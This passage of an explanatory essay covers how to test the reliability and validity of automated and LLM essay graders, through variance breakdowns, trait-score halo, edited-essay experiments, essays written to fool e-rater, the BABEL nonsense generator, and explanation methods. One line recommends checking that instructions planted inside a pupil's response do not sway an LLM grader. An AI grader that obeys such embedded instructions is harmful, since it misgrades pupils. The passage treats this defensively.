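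The number of essays needed depends on the smallest shift that would matter. If the changes for individual essays have a standard deviation of 50 points, the average change across 20 essays has a standard error of about 11, so a real shift of 19 points could easily look like chance. With 100 essays, the standard error is 5. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. Detecting a shift does not require human scores, but the examiners would need them to decide whether the old or the new version was closer to the right standard.

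### Splitting up the variance

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, puts these sources of variation into one calculation. Researchers have several graders score the same essays several times, then estimate how much each source contributes to the variance in scores. Sunkavalli's 12 models and three runs gave this breakdown:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
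|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same question | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Some models mark more harshly than others | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Models disagree about which essays are better | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Scores change between runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |
| Differences between questions, including how harshly models mark each one | 1,081 | 4.5% |

The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance that would carry over to other acceptable conditions:

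G = V_essay / (V_essay + V_error)

The variance counted in V_error depends on the claim. If a school only wants to know whether the same model would rank its pupils the same way again, the model's own preferences count as signal, and G is (13,716 + 3,471) / (13,716 + 3,471 + 1,877) = 0.90. If the school wants to know whether another model would rank them the same way, those preferences count as error and G falls to 0.72. If the actual score matters, as with a pass mark, differences in harshness also count as error and G falls to 0.59.

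The breakdown also shows that money is better spent on running different models than on rerunning the same one. Averaging three runs of one model raises the middle figure from 0.72 to 0.77, while averaging one run from each of three models raises it to 0.88.

A school that always uses the same model can legitimately disregard disagreement with other models, and the theory accommodates this by treating the model as fixed. The school can then claim only that its scores reflect the qualities this model scores highly. It would still have to show that the rubric gives credit for the same qualities, and the claim would no longer apply once the company withdrew the model.

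A grader can be consistent and still wrong if it repeats the same errors. Sonnet 4.6 met Sunkavalli's standard for self-consistency with a single run, but its scores averaged 189 points below the human scores. Rerunning the model would not have revealed this difference. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays and are not an ideal standard.

Some of this error is easy to correct. A testing programme can have people score 100 essays, calculate how harsh the model is on average, and adjust its scores to compensate. Sunkavalli tried this with Nova Lite and a pass mark of 600. Before the adjustment, the model wrongly failed 56% of all essays, meaning that the human score was a pass. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10%, but it also wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%. The adjustment corrects the model's average harshness but not its disagreements with human scorers about particular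 essays.

Errors that follow a feature of the writing are harder to spot. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, built such an error into artificial data to see which checks would find it. The data represented 120 short requests by learners of English, which three simulated models scored under four prompts, with five runs of each combination. The models gave extra credit for length, but the human raters did not.

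Repeated runs with the same model and prompt agreed at 0.93. The generalizability coefficient (G) for a single score was 0.74 when variation across prompts and models was included, and averaging over all of them raised it to 0.93. The averaged scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of three human raters. None of these measures revealed that the grader gave an extra 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of response length. Because every model rewarded length under every prompt, the G calculation counted the reward as real differences between responses. The variance it attributed to those differences was 1.09 for the machine scores and 0.87 for the human scores. Kishore found the fault by checking whether the gap between machine and human scores grew with length, which works only if someone thinks to check length.

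Each pupil wrote only one response, so neither breakdown includes the effect of how well the question happened to suit the pupil. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had 30 American college students write four pieces each in Chinese. Two human raters were more reliable overall than seven AI raters, though the AI raters were reasonably consistent on stories. Combining human and AI scores improved reliability. These estimates are imprecise because the study had only 30 students.

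### Separate marks or one impression

Suppose the state wants separate marks for content, organisation and language on the bus essay, so that teachers know what each pupil should practise. A pupil with a 5 for language and a 2 for content needs different help from one with the marks reversed. A grader that bases every mark on one overall impression might give both pupils 3s and 4s.

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) reports correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 between the separate marks for coverage, reasoning and terminology that three LLMs gave to 3,041 answers by computer science students. For one of the models, Qwen, the other two marks predicted about 98% of the variance in the coverage mark, so all three marks would have given a teacher little more information than one.

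High correlations between trait scores could reflect what psychologists call the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences marks that should be separate. They could also be correct, since students who know more material may also explain it better. Zhao and colleagues couldn't check how closely human marks for the same traits would have correlated, because the instructors had given only an overall grade.

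Sunkavalli tried to isolate this halo effect on two sets of American school essays. The method removes the variation in trait marks explained by the essay's overall quality, the rater's harshness and each trait's difficulty, then correlates what remains. On one set, the median correlation was 0.19 for the LLMs, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained raters. On the other set it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. So the models showed no more halo than people did. An earlier comparison had suggested that the models showed more, but it used different essays for the models and the people. Sunkavalli ran the better comparison only after seeing that result, and regards the question as unresolved.

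Asking about each trait in a separate prompt seems to help. In Sunkavalli's test with six cheaper models, it reduced the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) also reports better results on graduate students' English when the model answered each question independently. A lower correlation alone doesn't show that the trait marks are better, though, because a grader that assigned them at random would have no halo.

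Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, offer a better test, which compares each writer's trait scores with that writer's own average. They point out that a model can correlate well with human marks for a trait such as logic just by judging overall quality, because good writers tend to do well on everything. The single overall scores they obtained from LLMs correlated strongly with human marks for individual traits. A pupil who averages 4 but gets a 2 for logic has a relative weakness in logic, and a grader with only a general impression has no good way of finding it.

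Bannò and colleagues applied this test to 140 essays, most of them by Asian learners of English, using the combined judgments of 12 consistent raters as the standard. On several traits, the LLMs identified relative weaknesses better than a single human rater did, while the human identified relative strengths better. This suggests that the models' trait marks contain some separate information.

### Holistic scores, and higher-order and lower-order traits

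Writing teachers often distinguish higher-order concerns, such as content and organisation, from lower-order ones, such as grammar and vocabulary. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested how several open-weight models score both. The results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, compare its scores with human scores on two collections of essays by learners of English. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and the prompt named the traits without describing them.

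| Collection | Trait | Order | QWK | Average difference from human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | Higher | 0.57 | −0.12 |
| ELLIPSE | Syntax | Lower | 0.41 | −0.48 |
| ELLIPSE | Vocabulary | Lower | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| ELLIPSE | Phraseology | Lower | 0.25 | −0.74 |
| ELLIPSE | Conventions | Lower | 0.22 | −1.05 |
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | Lower | 0.20 | −1.04 |
| DREsS | Content | Higher | 0.39 | +0.18 |
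| DREsS | Organisation | Higher | 0.39 | −0.24 |
| DREsS | Language | Lower | 0.46 | −0.50 |

In both collections the model marked lower-order traits more harshly. Its agreement with human scores was not consistently lower for these traits, since its highest QWK in DREsS was for language. Even in ELLIPSE, harshness explains much of the low agreement. Putting Kucia and colleagues' averages and standard deviations into the formula for QWK implies a correlation with human scores of about 0.50 for grammar and 0.58 for cohesion, a much smaller gap than between the QWKs of 0.20 and 0.57. The model ranked essays by grammar nearly as well as by cohesion, but it took a point off almost everyone's grammar score. Kucia and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompts didn't say who the writers were, so the model may have applied the standards of native English.

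For a single overall score, the same model reached a QWK of 0.53 with a short prompt and 0.60 with the full rubric. For separate traits, the full rubric usually lowered agreement, and the average for ELLIPSE fell from 0.32 to 0.24. Kucia and colleagues conclude that LLMs handle holistic scoring better than trait scoring. That may be true, but the overall scores came from a different set of essays, with different pupils and raters, so the rubric was not the only difference.

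### Other tests, course grades and later writing

In 1959 the American psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check convergent and discriminant evidence together, the multitrait-multimethod table. It needs at least two traits and two ways of measuring each. For the bus essay, the examiners could compare the AI grader's marks for argument and language with teachers' marks for the same two traits in coursework. The correlations in this example are invented:

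| | AI: argument | AI: language | Teacher: argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: language | 0.80 | | |
| Teacher: argument | 0.45 | 0.43 | |
| Teacher: language | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The AI grader's mark for argument correlates at 0.45 with the teachers' mark for argument, which is convergent evidence. But it also correlates at 0.44 with the teachers' mark for language, so there is almost no discriminant evidence that it measures argument in particular. The evidence is better for the AI grader's language mark, which correlates at 0.55 with the teachers' language mark and 0.43 with their argument mark. The AI grader's two marks correlate at 0.80 with each other, while the teachers' two correlate at only 0.50, so some of that 0.80 probably comes from the grader rather than the pupils.

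Yigal Attali used this approach in his 2007 study of e-rater. He compared the human and e-rater essay scores of candidates who had sat the TOEFL twice within a short time with their results in reading, listening and multiple-choice writing. When e-rater used weights chosen to predict human scores, its scores measured essentially the same construct as the human scores, but more reliably. They also correlated more strongly with the other parts of the test.

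E-rater could produce stronger correlations without judging writing better, because random error weakens a score's correlation with every other measure. Suppose the lasting skill behind the essay scores correlates at 0.70 with reading skill, and the reading test has a reliability of 0.90. If the human essay scores have a reliability of 0.60, they will correlate with the reading test at 0.70 × √(0.60 × 0.90) = 0.51. Machine scores that measure the same skill with a reliability of 0.80 will correlate at 0.59. Attali attributed e-rater's advantage to this difference in reliability. His results are good evidence that e-rater measured proficiency in English, but correlations with reading and listening tests can't show whether it recognised a good argument.

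Studies of this kind on LLM graders appear to be rare. Kishore cites reviews of AI-assisted language assessment that found very few studies explicitly considered validity. Casabianca and colleagues want testing programmes to correlate LLM scores with the rest of the test, with other tests and, where relevant, with later performance, and to compare the results with those for human scores. In their TOEFL data, GPT-4's scores still correlated at 0.32 with human ratings after they controlled for e-rater's scores, so GPT-4's scores reflected something that raters rewarded and e-rater missed. An outside measure of argument could help to identify it.

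Figures do exist for one outside variable, essay length. In Kucia and colleagues' data, human scores on a collection of American school essays correlated with length at 0.71, and Llama's at 0.47. On ELLIPSE, the correlations were 0.18 for human scores and 0.33 for Llama's, and on DREsS the two were about equal. Kucia and colleagues interpret the American result as a sign that Llama avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality. That may be right, but noisier scores would also correlate less with length, because noise weakens correlations with any variable. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether Llama's scores predicted some better measure of writing as well as the human scores did.

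For the bus essay, that measure could be a history essay the following year. The examiners would have people and the AI grader score the same bus essays, then correlate each set of scores with the history essay marks. The teachers marking the history essays shouldn't have seen either set. The examiners would need many pupils, because with 200, a correlation of 0.45 has a margin of error of about 0.11. They would also have to collect the history marks before the state used the bus essay scores. If the state excused pupils with a 4 or above from the extra writing course, the others might improve because of the course, and a grader that had correctly identified the weaker writers would seem to have predicted badly.

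## Experiments that alter the response

Researchers can test whether length itself raises an AI grader's scores by lengthening an essay without improving it and having the grader score both versions. Both versions are based on the same pupil's essay, so differences between pupils can't explain a change in the score, though they could explain a correlation between length and scores.

### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

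Suppose researchers take an essay about buses and add a paragraph that restates its introduction, and the mark rises from 4 to 5. The grader is adding construct-irrelevant variance. Suppose they instead edit the original essay so that it reports the opposite of what the first article says, and the mark stays at 4. The score leaves out accurate use of the articles, which is construct underrepresentation.

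A grader has to pass both tests, because a program that can't judge essays could easily pass either one alone. A program that gave every essay a 4 would never raise a score for padding, and one that took off a point after any edit would always lower the score of an essay changed to misreport the article.

Researchers have to decide beforehand which changes should affect the score, and the same edit can matter on one task but not on another. Spelling mistakes should lower the score on the bus essay, but not on a social studies exam that uses the same articles to test understanding.

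Rubrics rarely specify how many spelling mistakes are worth a point. To get a figure, researchers can have human raters score both versions too, and compare the average changes:

excess effect = (M_altered − M_original) − (H_altered − H_original)

M is the machine's average score and H is the raters'. If misreporting the article lowers the raters' average by 1.2 points and the machine's by 0.3, the excess effect is −0.3 + 1.2 = 0.9, so the machine is 0.9 points too lenient about this error. Like the agreement statistics, the formula can't detect a fault that the machine shares with the raters.

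### A protocol and a trial

Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, turned this reasoning into a protocol. Besides the usual check of agreement with human ratings, it has four tests:

| Test | What researchers do | What a good grader should show |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half | Score two halves of each essay separately | A high correlation between the halves |
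| Small noise | Insert about 10 typos | A correlation above 0.90 with the original scores and almost no fall in the average |
| Degradation | Insert 50 typos, or damage the structure | A clear and systematic fall |
| Subgroups | Compare accuracy and average error across groups | Similar accuracy, and an average error near zero |

They tried it on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, using 12,976 essays on the eight topics of the Hewlett competition. They fine-tuned the model on 60% of the essays and kept the rest for validation and testing. One version predicted each essay's score from 0 to 1, and another predicted only whether the score was above 0.5, in effect a pass or a fail.

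For the split-half test, they cut each essay in two by counting sentences. Half an essay gives a grader less to go on than a whole one, so they adjusted the correlation between halves, r, with the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the whole = 2r / (1 + r)

The version that predicted scores had an r of 0.66 on the test essays, or 0.80 after adjustment. Its adjusted coefficients ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 across the training, validation and test essays, while those of the pass/fail version ranged from 0.91 to 0.92.

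The pass/fail figures look better mainly because of the statistic behind them, Yule's Q:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a is the share of essays in which both halves failed (60.6% of the test essays), d is the share in which both passed (17.9%), and b and c are the shares with one of each (15.1% and 6.5%). These shares give a Q of 0.84, or 0.91 after the adjustment. But the halves agreed on only 78.5% of essays, when chance would produce 59%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance directly, is 0.48 for the same table. The range from 0.77 to 0.80 is the better guide.

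A grader can also get a high split-half coefficient without judging essays well. A program that only counted spelling mistakes would get a high one, since pupils tend to spell about as well in the second half of an essay as in the first. A grader that judged argument correctly might get a lower one, because a pupil can state a position clearly and then answer an objection badly. Debelak and Ziegler accept that the halves may differ in quality, so they expect the highest achievable coefficient to be below 1.

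About 64% of whole test essays passed, compared with 33% of first halves and 24% of second halves. Debelak and Ziegler suggest that the model may mark shorter essays down. That is plausible, but an essay missing half its argument is also worse than a complete one, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

They then inserted random letters at random places in each essay. These are the results on the test essays:

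| | 10 letters | 50 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Passing essays that now failed | 14% | 36% |
| Failing essays that now passed | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Yule's Q, before and after | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Correlation of predicted scores, before and after | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Debelak and Ziegler describe the model as robust, and the correlation of 0.98 meets their standard. But the fall is hard to call negligible when one in seven passing essays fails after ten stray letters are added. Yule's Q does not reflect this, because it stays close to 1 whenever very few essays change from pass to fail or very few change from fail to pass.

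Ten typos may not be a small change, since in the five sets of short responses they can damage one word in every 10 to 17. On the four topics that tested only reading, spelling errors should not lower the score as long as a reader can follow the answer. The published results combine all eight topics, so the fall in scores after 50 typos, which Debelak and Ziegler count as evidence of validity, could be evidence against it on those four.

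Debelak and Ziegler's trial of this degradation test used only typos, so a spelling checker would pass it too. Their protocol also allows for damage to an essay's structure. They write that a theory of writing should decide which changes are minor, and that stray punctuation might matter less than faults in structure or argument. A few essays scored higher with the typos in. Debelak and Ziegler suspect that a random letter sometimes creates a word fragment that the model associates with better essays.

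The collection contains no information about the pupils' sex, age or background, so Debelak and Ziegler compared topics to illustrate the subgroup test. The pass/fail version agreed with the human result on 92% of test essays for topic 4 and on 73% for topic 8. On topic 8 it passed half the essays that human raters had failed, and its overall pass rate was 12 percentage points too high. The version that predicted scores looked much fairer, with average errors between −0.01 and 0.04 on every topic. Debelak and Ziegler concluded that this version had no systematic bias.

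These results are compatible, because even a small average error can move many essays across a cut score if they cluster near it. Topic 8 had only about 150 test essays, so its wide gap may be partly chance. But a state that gave different pupils different topics would need to investigate a gap like this before using the grader to decide who passes.

### Essays written to fool e-rater

Researchers at ETS challenged their own grader well before they used it on the GRE. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, explained to 27 people how e-rater worked and asked them to write essays that it would score too high or too low. The writers included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own writing specialists. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer was attempting, scored the 63 essays as well. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for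 the GRE® revised General Test*, published a summary of the results:

| Writer's prediction | Essays | Right direction | Right by a point or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-rater will score it too high | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| E-rater will score it too low | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The last column is safer to rely on because a half-point gap between a machine's score and the average of two readers' scores can easily arise by chance. The readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other but only at 0.42 and 0.37 with e-rater's. These correlations are weak evidence about ordinary essays, because the writers intended theirs to make e-rater's scores differ from the readers'.

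The most successful trick was to repeat paragraphs several times. Writers also got high scores for rambling or illogical essays that used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, adds that some of the overrated essays agreed with an argument they were supposed to analyse. Besides rewarding irrelevant features, e-rater missed relevant ones, so essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions scored too low.

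Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if used alone in a high-stakes test. ETS began using it alongside human raters on GRE essays in 2008. Later versions flag repetitive essays and send them directly to human raters, according to Powers and colleagues' 2014 summary.

### A generator of fluent nonsense

In 2014, Les Perelman, a writing scholar at MIT, and three undergraduates wrote a program that turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking gibberish. They called it the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. One of its essays contains the claim that "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity".

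*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports e-rater's scores for 38 of these essays on ETS's practice website for the GRE. All scored between 4 and 6, and 16 got the top score of 6. Perelman had lengthened many by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords, and 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. The 38 leave out at least one essay that failed. According to Perelman's website, the practice service gave that essay a 0 as off topic and warned that it was too long.

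ETS confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays for five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version with additional features, including one for coherence, gave somewhat lower scores on some tasks, but Cahill and colleagues still considered the scores much too high.

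They then trained a second program to recognise BABEL essays from the features e-rater already calculates. It sorted 41,260 nonsense and genuine essays without a mistake. It also flagged 90 of 434,656 essays by real test takers, and human raters had given 89 of those a score of 1 or judged them unscorable. On a high-stakes test, flagged essays go to a person.

Perelman called this a solution to a problem that didn't exist, since nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. Pupils can instead memorise rare words and pad their sentences, and he doubted that the detector would catch these tactics. Cahill and colleagues had themselves expected text with only some nonsense in it to be harder to identify, because their detector relies on BABEL's vocabulary being so extreme that it hardly overlaps with that of real essays.

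Milder tricks may also raise scores less. In an earlier ETS experiment cited by Cahill and colleagues, Bejar and others replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman objected that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, so changes between ten fancy words and complete gibberish remained largely untested.

The detector flags nonsense essays but doesn't change how e-rater scores other essays. If e-rater gives too much credit for rare words, it also does so in sincere essays, which the detector doesn't flag. This is a reason to treat BABEL as evidence about what e-rater measured, even though it was never a realistic way to cheat.

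### Writing style in mathematics, programming and essays

LLM graders can recognise a correct idea in many wordings, which should make them less dependent on surface features. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested this on two prompted graders, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They wrote a sound answer to each of 60 questions, 20 each for mathematics, programming and essays on social issues. They then rewrote every answer in three ways: with grammar errors, in slang, and in phrasing typical of people who learned English as a second language. In the slang version, one mathematics answer became "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

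The prompt told the models to ignore grammar, spelling, style and informality. On essays, both models still took off marks. The table gives the average loss on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 combinations of model, subject and rewriting produced a statistically significant loss, of 0.40 points. The penalties on essays were large and consistent. The published averages and effect sizes imply that Qwen deducted exactly one point from 18 of the 20 essays with non-native phrasing and nothing from the other two.

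Jadhav and colleagues told the models to ignore style in every prompt, and the penalties remained, which is reason enough not to rely on that instruction. Because no prompt omitted it, the experiment can't show whether the penalties would have been larger without it. The experiment therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that a prompt can't override what the models have learned to associate with poor work.

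They attribute the contrast between subjects to how subjective the grading is. A step such as "2x = 8" stays the same when a mathematics answer is rewritten in slang, so the answer keeps its content. An essay's content is harder to hold constant, because slang can make a claim vaguer or an argument less persuasive. No independent raters scored the rewritten essays to check that the arguments were still as strong. Some of the 1.90-point difference may therefore fairly reflect weaker essays, though probably not most of it.

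### Length

Perelman's results suggest that e-rater rewarded length, and the evidence on LLMs is mixed. In *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers*, Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and three human examiners mark short answers by German students of macroeconomics. The human examiners gave an average of 0.94 points to answers of up to 277 characters and 1.68 to longer ones. GPT-4 gave averages of 1.33 and 2.33 respectively.

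In a regression, GPT-4 gave longer answers more points than shorter answers with the same marks from human examiners. The averages don't demonstrate this preference, because GPT-4 gave both short and long answers about 40% more points than the examiners did. When GPT-4 ranked five answers from best to worst instead of scoring them, length made no detectable difference.

Telling GPT-4 to ignore length barely changed the effect. Al Zubaer and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model check the answer for each element of the sample solution and then count those it found, which halved the effect. This fix suits questions with a list of points that earn credit and would be harder to apply to the bus essay.

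On school essays, however, human scores were more strongly correlated with length than model scores were. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compares 18 models with human raters on 1,000 essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73, while the models' correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.51, with a median of 0.42. Among essays to which the typical model gave similar scores, human raters still scored the longer ones higher.

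The human raters may have confused length with quality, or the longer essays may have developed their arguments more fully and received too little credit for it from the models. Neither comparison altered any answers, so neither shows which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by writing two longer versions of each essay, one that repeats what it already says and one that adds a relevant piece of evidence from the source. A good grader would raise the score only for the second version.

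### Off-topic text and factual errors

An off-topic essay tests whether the grader requires an answer to the question or only good writing. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes an experiment, on a scoring system built with GPT-5 models, that compares off-topic responses that have the qualities that earn marks under the rubric with off-topic responses that don't. If a well-argued essay about school uniforms scores much better on the bus question than a rambling one does, the grader is giving credit for argument regardless of its topic. A testing programme should also check that any instructions to the grader within a response don't affect the score.

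Adding factual errors to a response requires more careful editing, because a change of wording can alter the meaning by accident. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports an experiment in which software added typos, scanning errors and random words to students' answers, or replaced words with synonyms. The synonyms reduced the grader's agreement with the correct marks the most, although synonyms should preserve an answer's meaning. The researchers examined two answers that the grader had wrongly rejected and found that a substitution could change the meaning or break the grammar. For example, an automatic thesaurus might turn "free buses" into "liberated buses", and marking the answer down would then be justified.

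The same result is mildly encouraging about factual accuracy, since it suggests that an LLM grader can detect when one changed word makes an answer wrong. To test this deliberately, researchers could make two equally small edits to the same answer. If a pupil correctly writes that passenger numbers "rose" after fares ended, they could change the word to "increased" in one copy and "fell" in another. Length, grammar and tone would stay almost the same, so any difference between the two scores would come from the fact. An LLM grader might well score the copies differently, but a school would have to run this test on its own questions and articles, because a model that detects an error about a well-known subject may miss one about a local bus fare.

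### Answers written by machines

If LLM graders prefer text written by LLMs, pupils who use a chatbot for their coursework benefit from both the chatbot's help and the grader's bias. Al Zubaer and colleagues tested for this preference by putting an answer written by GPT-3.5 into 39 of their 60 sets of five answers, without telling the examiners or GPT-4. They varied how accurate the GPT-3.5 answers were. GPT-4 showed no statistically significant preference for these answers, in marks or in ranks, after the regression controlled for the human examiners' judgments.

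The estimate is imprecise because only 39 answers were machine-written. When GPT-4 marked answers one at a time, the estimated advantage for machine-written answers was 0.27, with a standard error of about 0.2. An extra point from one human examiner was worth between 0.37 and 0.77 on the same scale. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no preference to one as large as an extra point from one examiner. They also cover only one model grading the work of an older one from the same company, on short answers to six questions. A school whose pupils write with the same model that grades their work would need to test for this preference again.

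### From edited texts to real pupils

An experiment can show how a feature changes an essay's score, but finding out how often the feature appears requires a sample of real essays. If slang lowers an essay's score by one point and 10% of pupils use that much slang, the state's average falls by 0.1 points. If 1% do, it falls by 0.01 points, although each of those pupils still loses one point.

Artificial errors also differ from real ones. Pupils misspell difficult words, often by writing them as they sound, and rarely add a stray letter to "the". *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* treats random errors as a worst case for this reason. Features of real writing also occur together. A pupil who writes informally may also write less, organise the essay differently and choose other examples, and the effects of these differences on the grade may add up or cancel out. The essays that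 Jadhav and colleagues rewrote were all sound, so the results may not carry over to weak essays, where informal phrasing and muddled reasoning can be hard to tell apart. Testing whether a grader treats real groups of pupils differently requires studies of their own writing.

Editing essays also does not show what pupils will do once they know how a grader behaves. A pupil who adds 500 words has less time to think, a constraint that a researcher editing the essay does not face. Some pupils will try such tactics anyway. Perelman recounts Kenneth Bruffee's 1983 observation about placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of papers that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The human readers recognised the coaching at once.

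An exam board could reproduce this behaviour more closely by repeating the 2001 challenge with pupils instead of experts. It would give them the usual time limit, tell them what is publicly known about the grader, and pay them for each point by which their machine score exceeds their score from human raters.

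## Explanations and studies of the model's inner workings

Editing an essay shows which edits change its score, but not how the grader arrives at the score. The 2014 *Standards* call evidence of this process "response-process evidence." Researchers can collect it from human raters through think-aloud studies, in which raters describe their thoughts while they mark. The researchers then compare what the raters say with the rubric. If a rater keeps remarking on the handwriting in the bus essays and never mentions the articles, the rater isn't applying the rubric, even if the scores look normal.

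Williamson summarises research of this kind on English exams, which found that markers change strategy with the task. They match a short answer against the correct one, scan a longer answer for a particular element, and evaluate or scrutinise a response that calls for subject knowledge, such as an argument or an unexpected answer. They also rely on a remembered sense of what each level looks like, which goes beyond the written criteria.

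Think-aloud evidence is also limited, because people can't give complete and faithful accounts of how they reach decisions, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. Some suspect that seemingly slow, reflective marking is made up of many quick judgments, and that markers report only the combined result.

### Which words moved the score

Word-importance methods estimate how much each word or sentence in a response affects the score. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are the best known.

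A saliency map highlights the words with the largest calculated effect on a model's output. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a program calculates how much the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. This calculation needs the model's parameters, so examiners can't do it for a grader they reach only through a company's website.

LIME needs only the grader's scores. It makes many copies of an essay with random words removed, has the grader score them, and fits a simple regression that predicts the score from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If removing "congestion" lowers the predicted score by 0.3, the word's importance is 0.3.

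SHAP adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members:

importance of a sentence = average of (score with the sentence − score without it)

The average covers every possible order of adding the essay's sentences. Suppose a very short bus essay has one sentence that takes a position and one that gives evidence. The grader gives 1 to a blank page, 2 to the position alone, 1 to the evidence alone and 4 to both. The position adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its importance is 2. The evidence adds 0 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its importance is 1. Together they account for the whole rise from 1 to 4. An essay of 20 sentences has over a million possible subsets, so in practice programs score only a sample of them.

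A list of important sentences can itself be wrong, and deleting the sentences is one way to check it. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, did this with transcripts of mathematics lessons, which graders scored from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. For fine-tuned graders, SHAP chose the ten most important sentences in each transcript. Prompted LLMs chose their own ten. The table gives the average fall in score for each sentence removed, with randomly chosen sentences for comparison:

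| Grader | Chosen by | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Across all the models tested, the average was 0.018 for SHAP and 0.017 for the LLMs' choices, so these figures don't support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP is more faithful. Swapping the lists gave better evidence. Removing the LLMs' sentences affected the fine-tuned graders much less than removing SHAP's, though the sentences an LLM chooses for itself can hardly be expected to be the ones that affect BERT's scores. More surprisingly, removing SHAP's top sentence often shifted the LLMs' scores too. SHAP's and the LLMs' choices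 overlapped on only one or two sentences in ten.

The fine-tuned graders were also inaccurate. The best had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as giving every transcript the median score, so a faithful explanation of how these graders work is little evidence of how an accurate one works.

Even a faithful list shows only which parts of an essay affected the score, not why. If SHAP picks out "The first article says that fares raise $40 million a year", the grader may have responded to the evidence, the number or just the presence of another long sentence. Bueno and colleagues didn't check whether the chosen sentences were relevant to the rubric. Bulut and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, would have subject experts review the results for this reason. These methods also can't highlight what a pupil left out, even when an essay gets a 3 because it has no reply to the opposing side.

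### The reasons a grader gives

A prompted grader can also explain its score in sentences that look like a think-aloud report. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the score.

Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, examined one kind of plausibility, the similarity between LLMs' rationales and a human rater's. Seven LLMs scored 30 emails about climate change by American college students learning Chinese, and gave reasons for their scores. The researchers converted each rationale into an embedding and compared it with the embedding of a certified rater's rationale for the same email. A similarity of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

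| Model | QWK with the rater | Similarity when scores matched | Similarity when scores differed by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 (one email) |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Hua and colleagues report that a model's rationales were consistently more similar to the rater's when their scores matched, but their figures show the opposite for six of the seven models. The differences are small and based on few emails, so agreement on scores appears largely unrelated to similarity of reasons. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the rater's, but o1's reasons were closer to the rater's.

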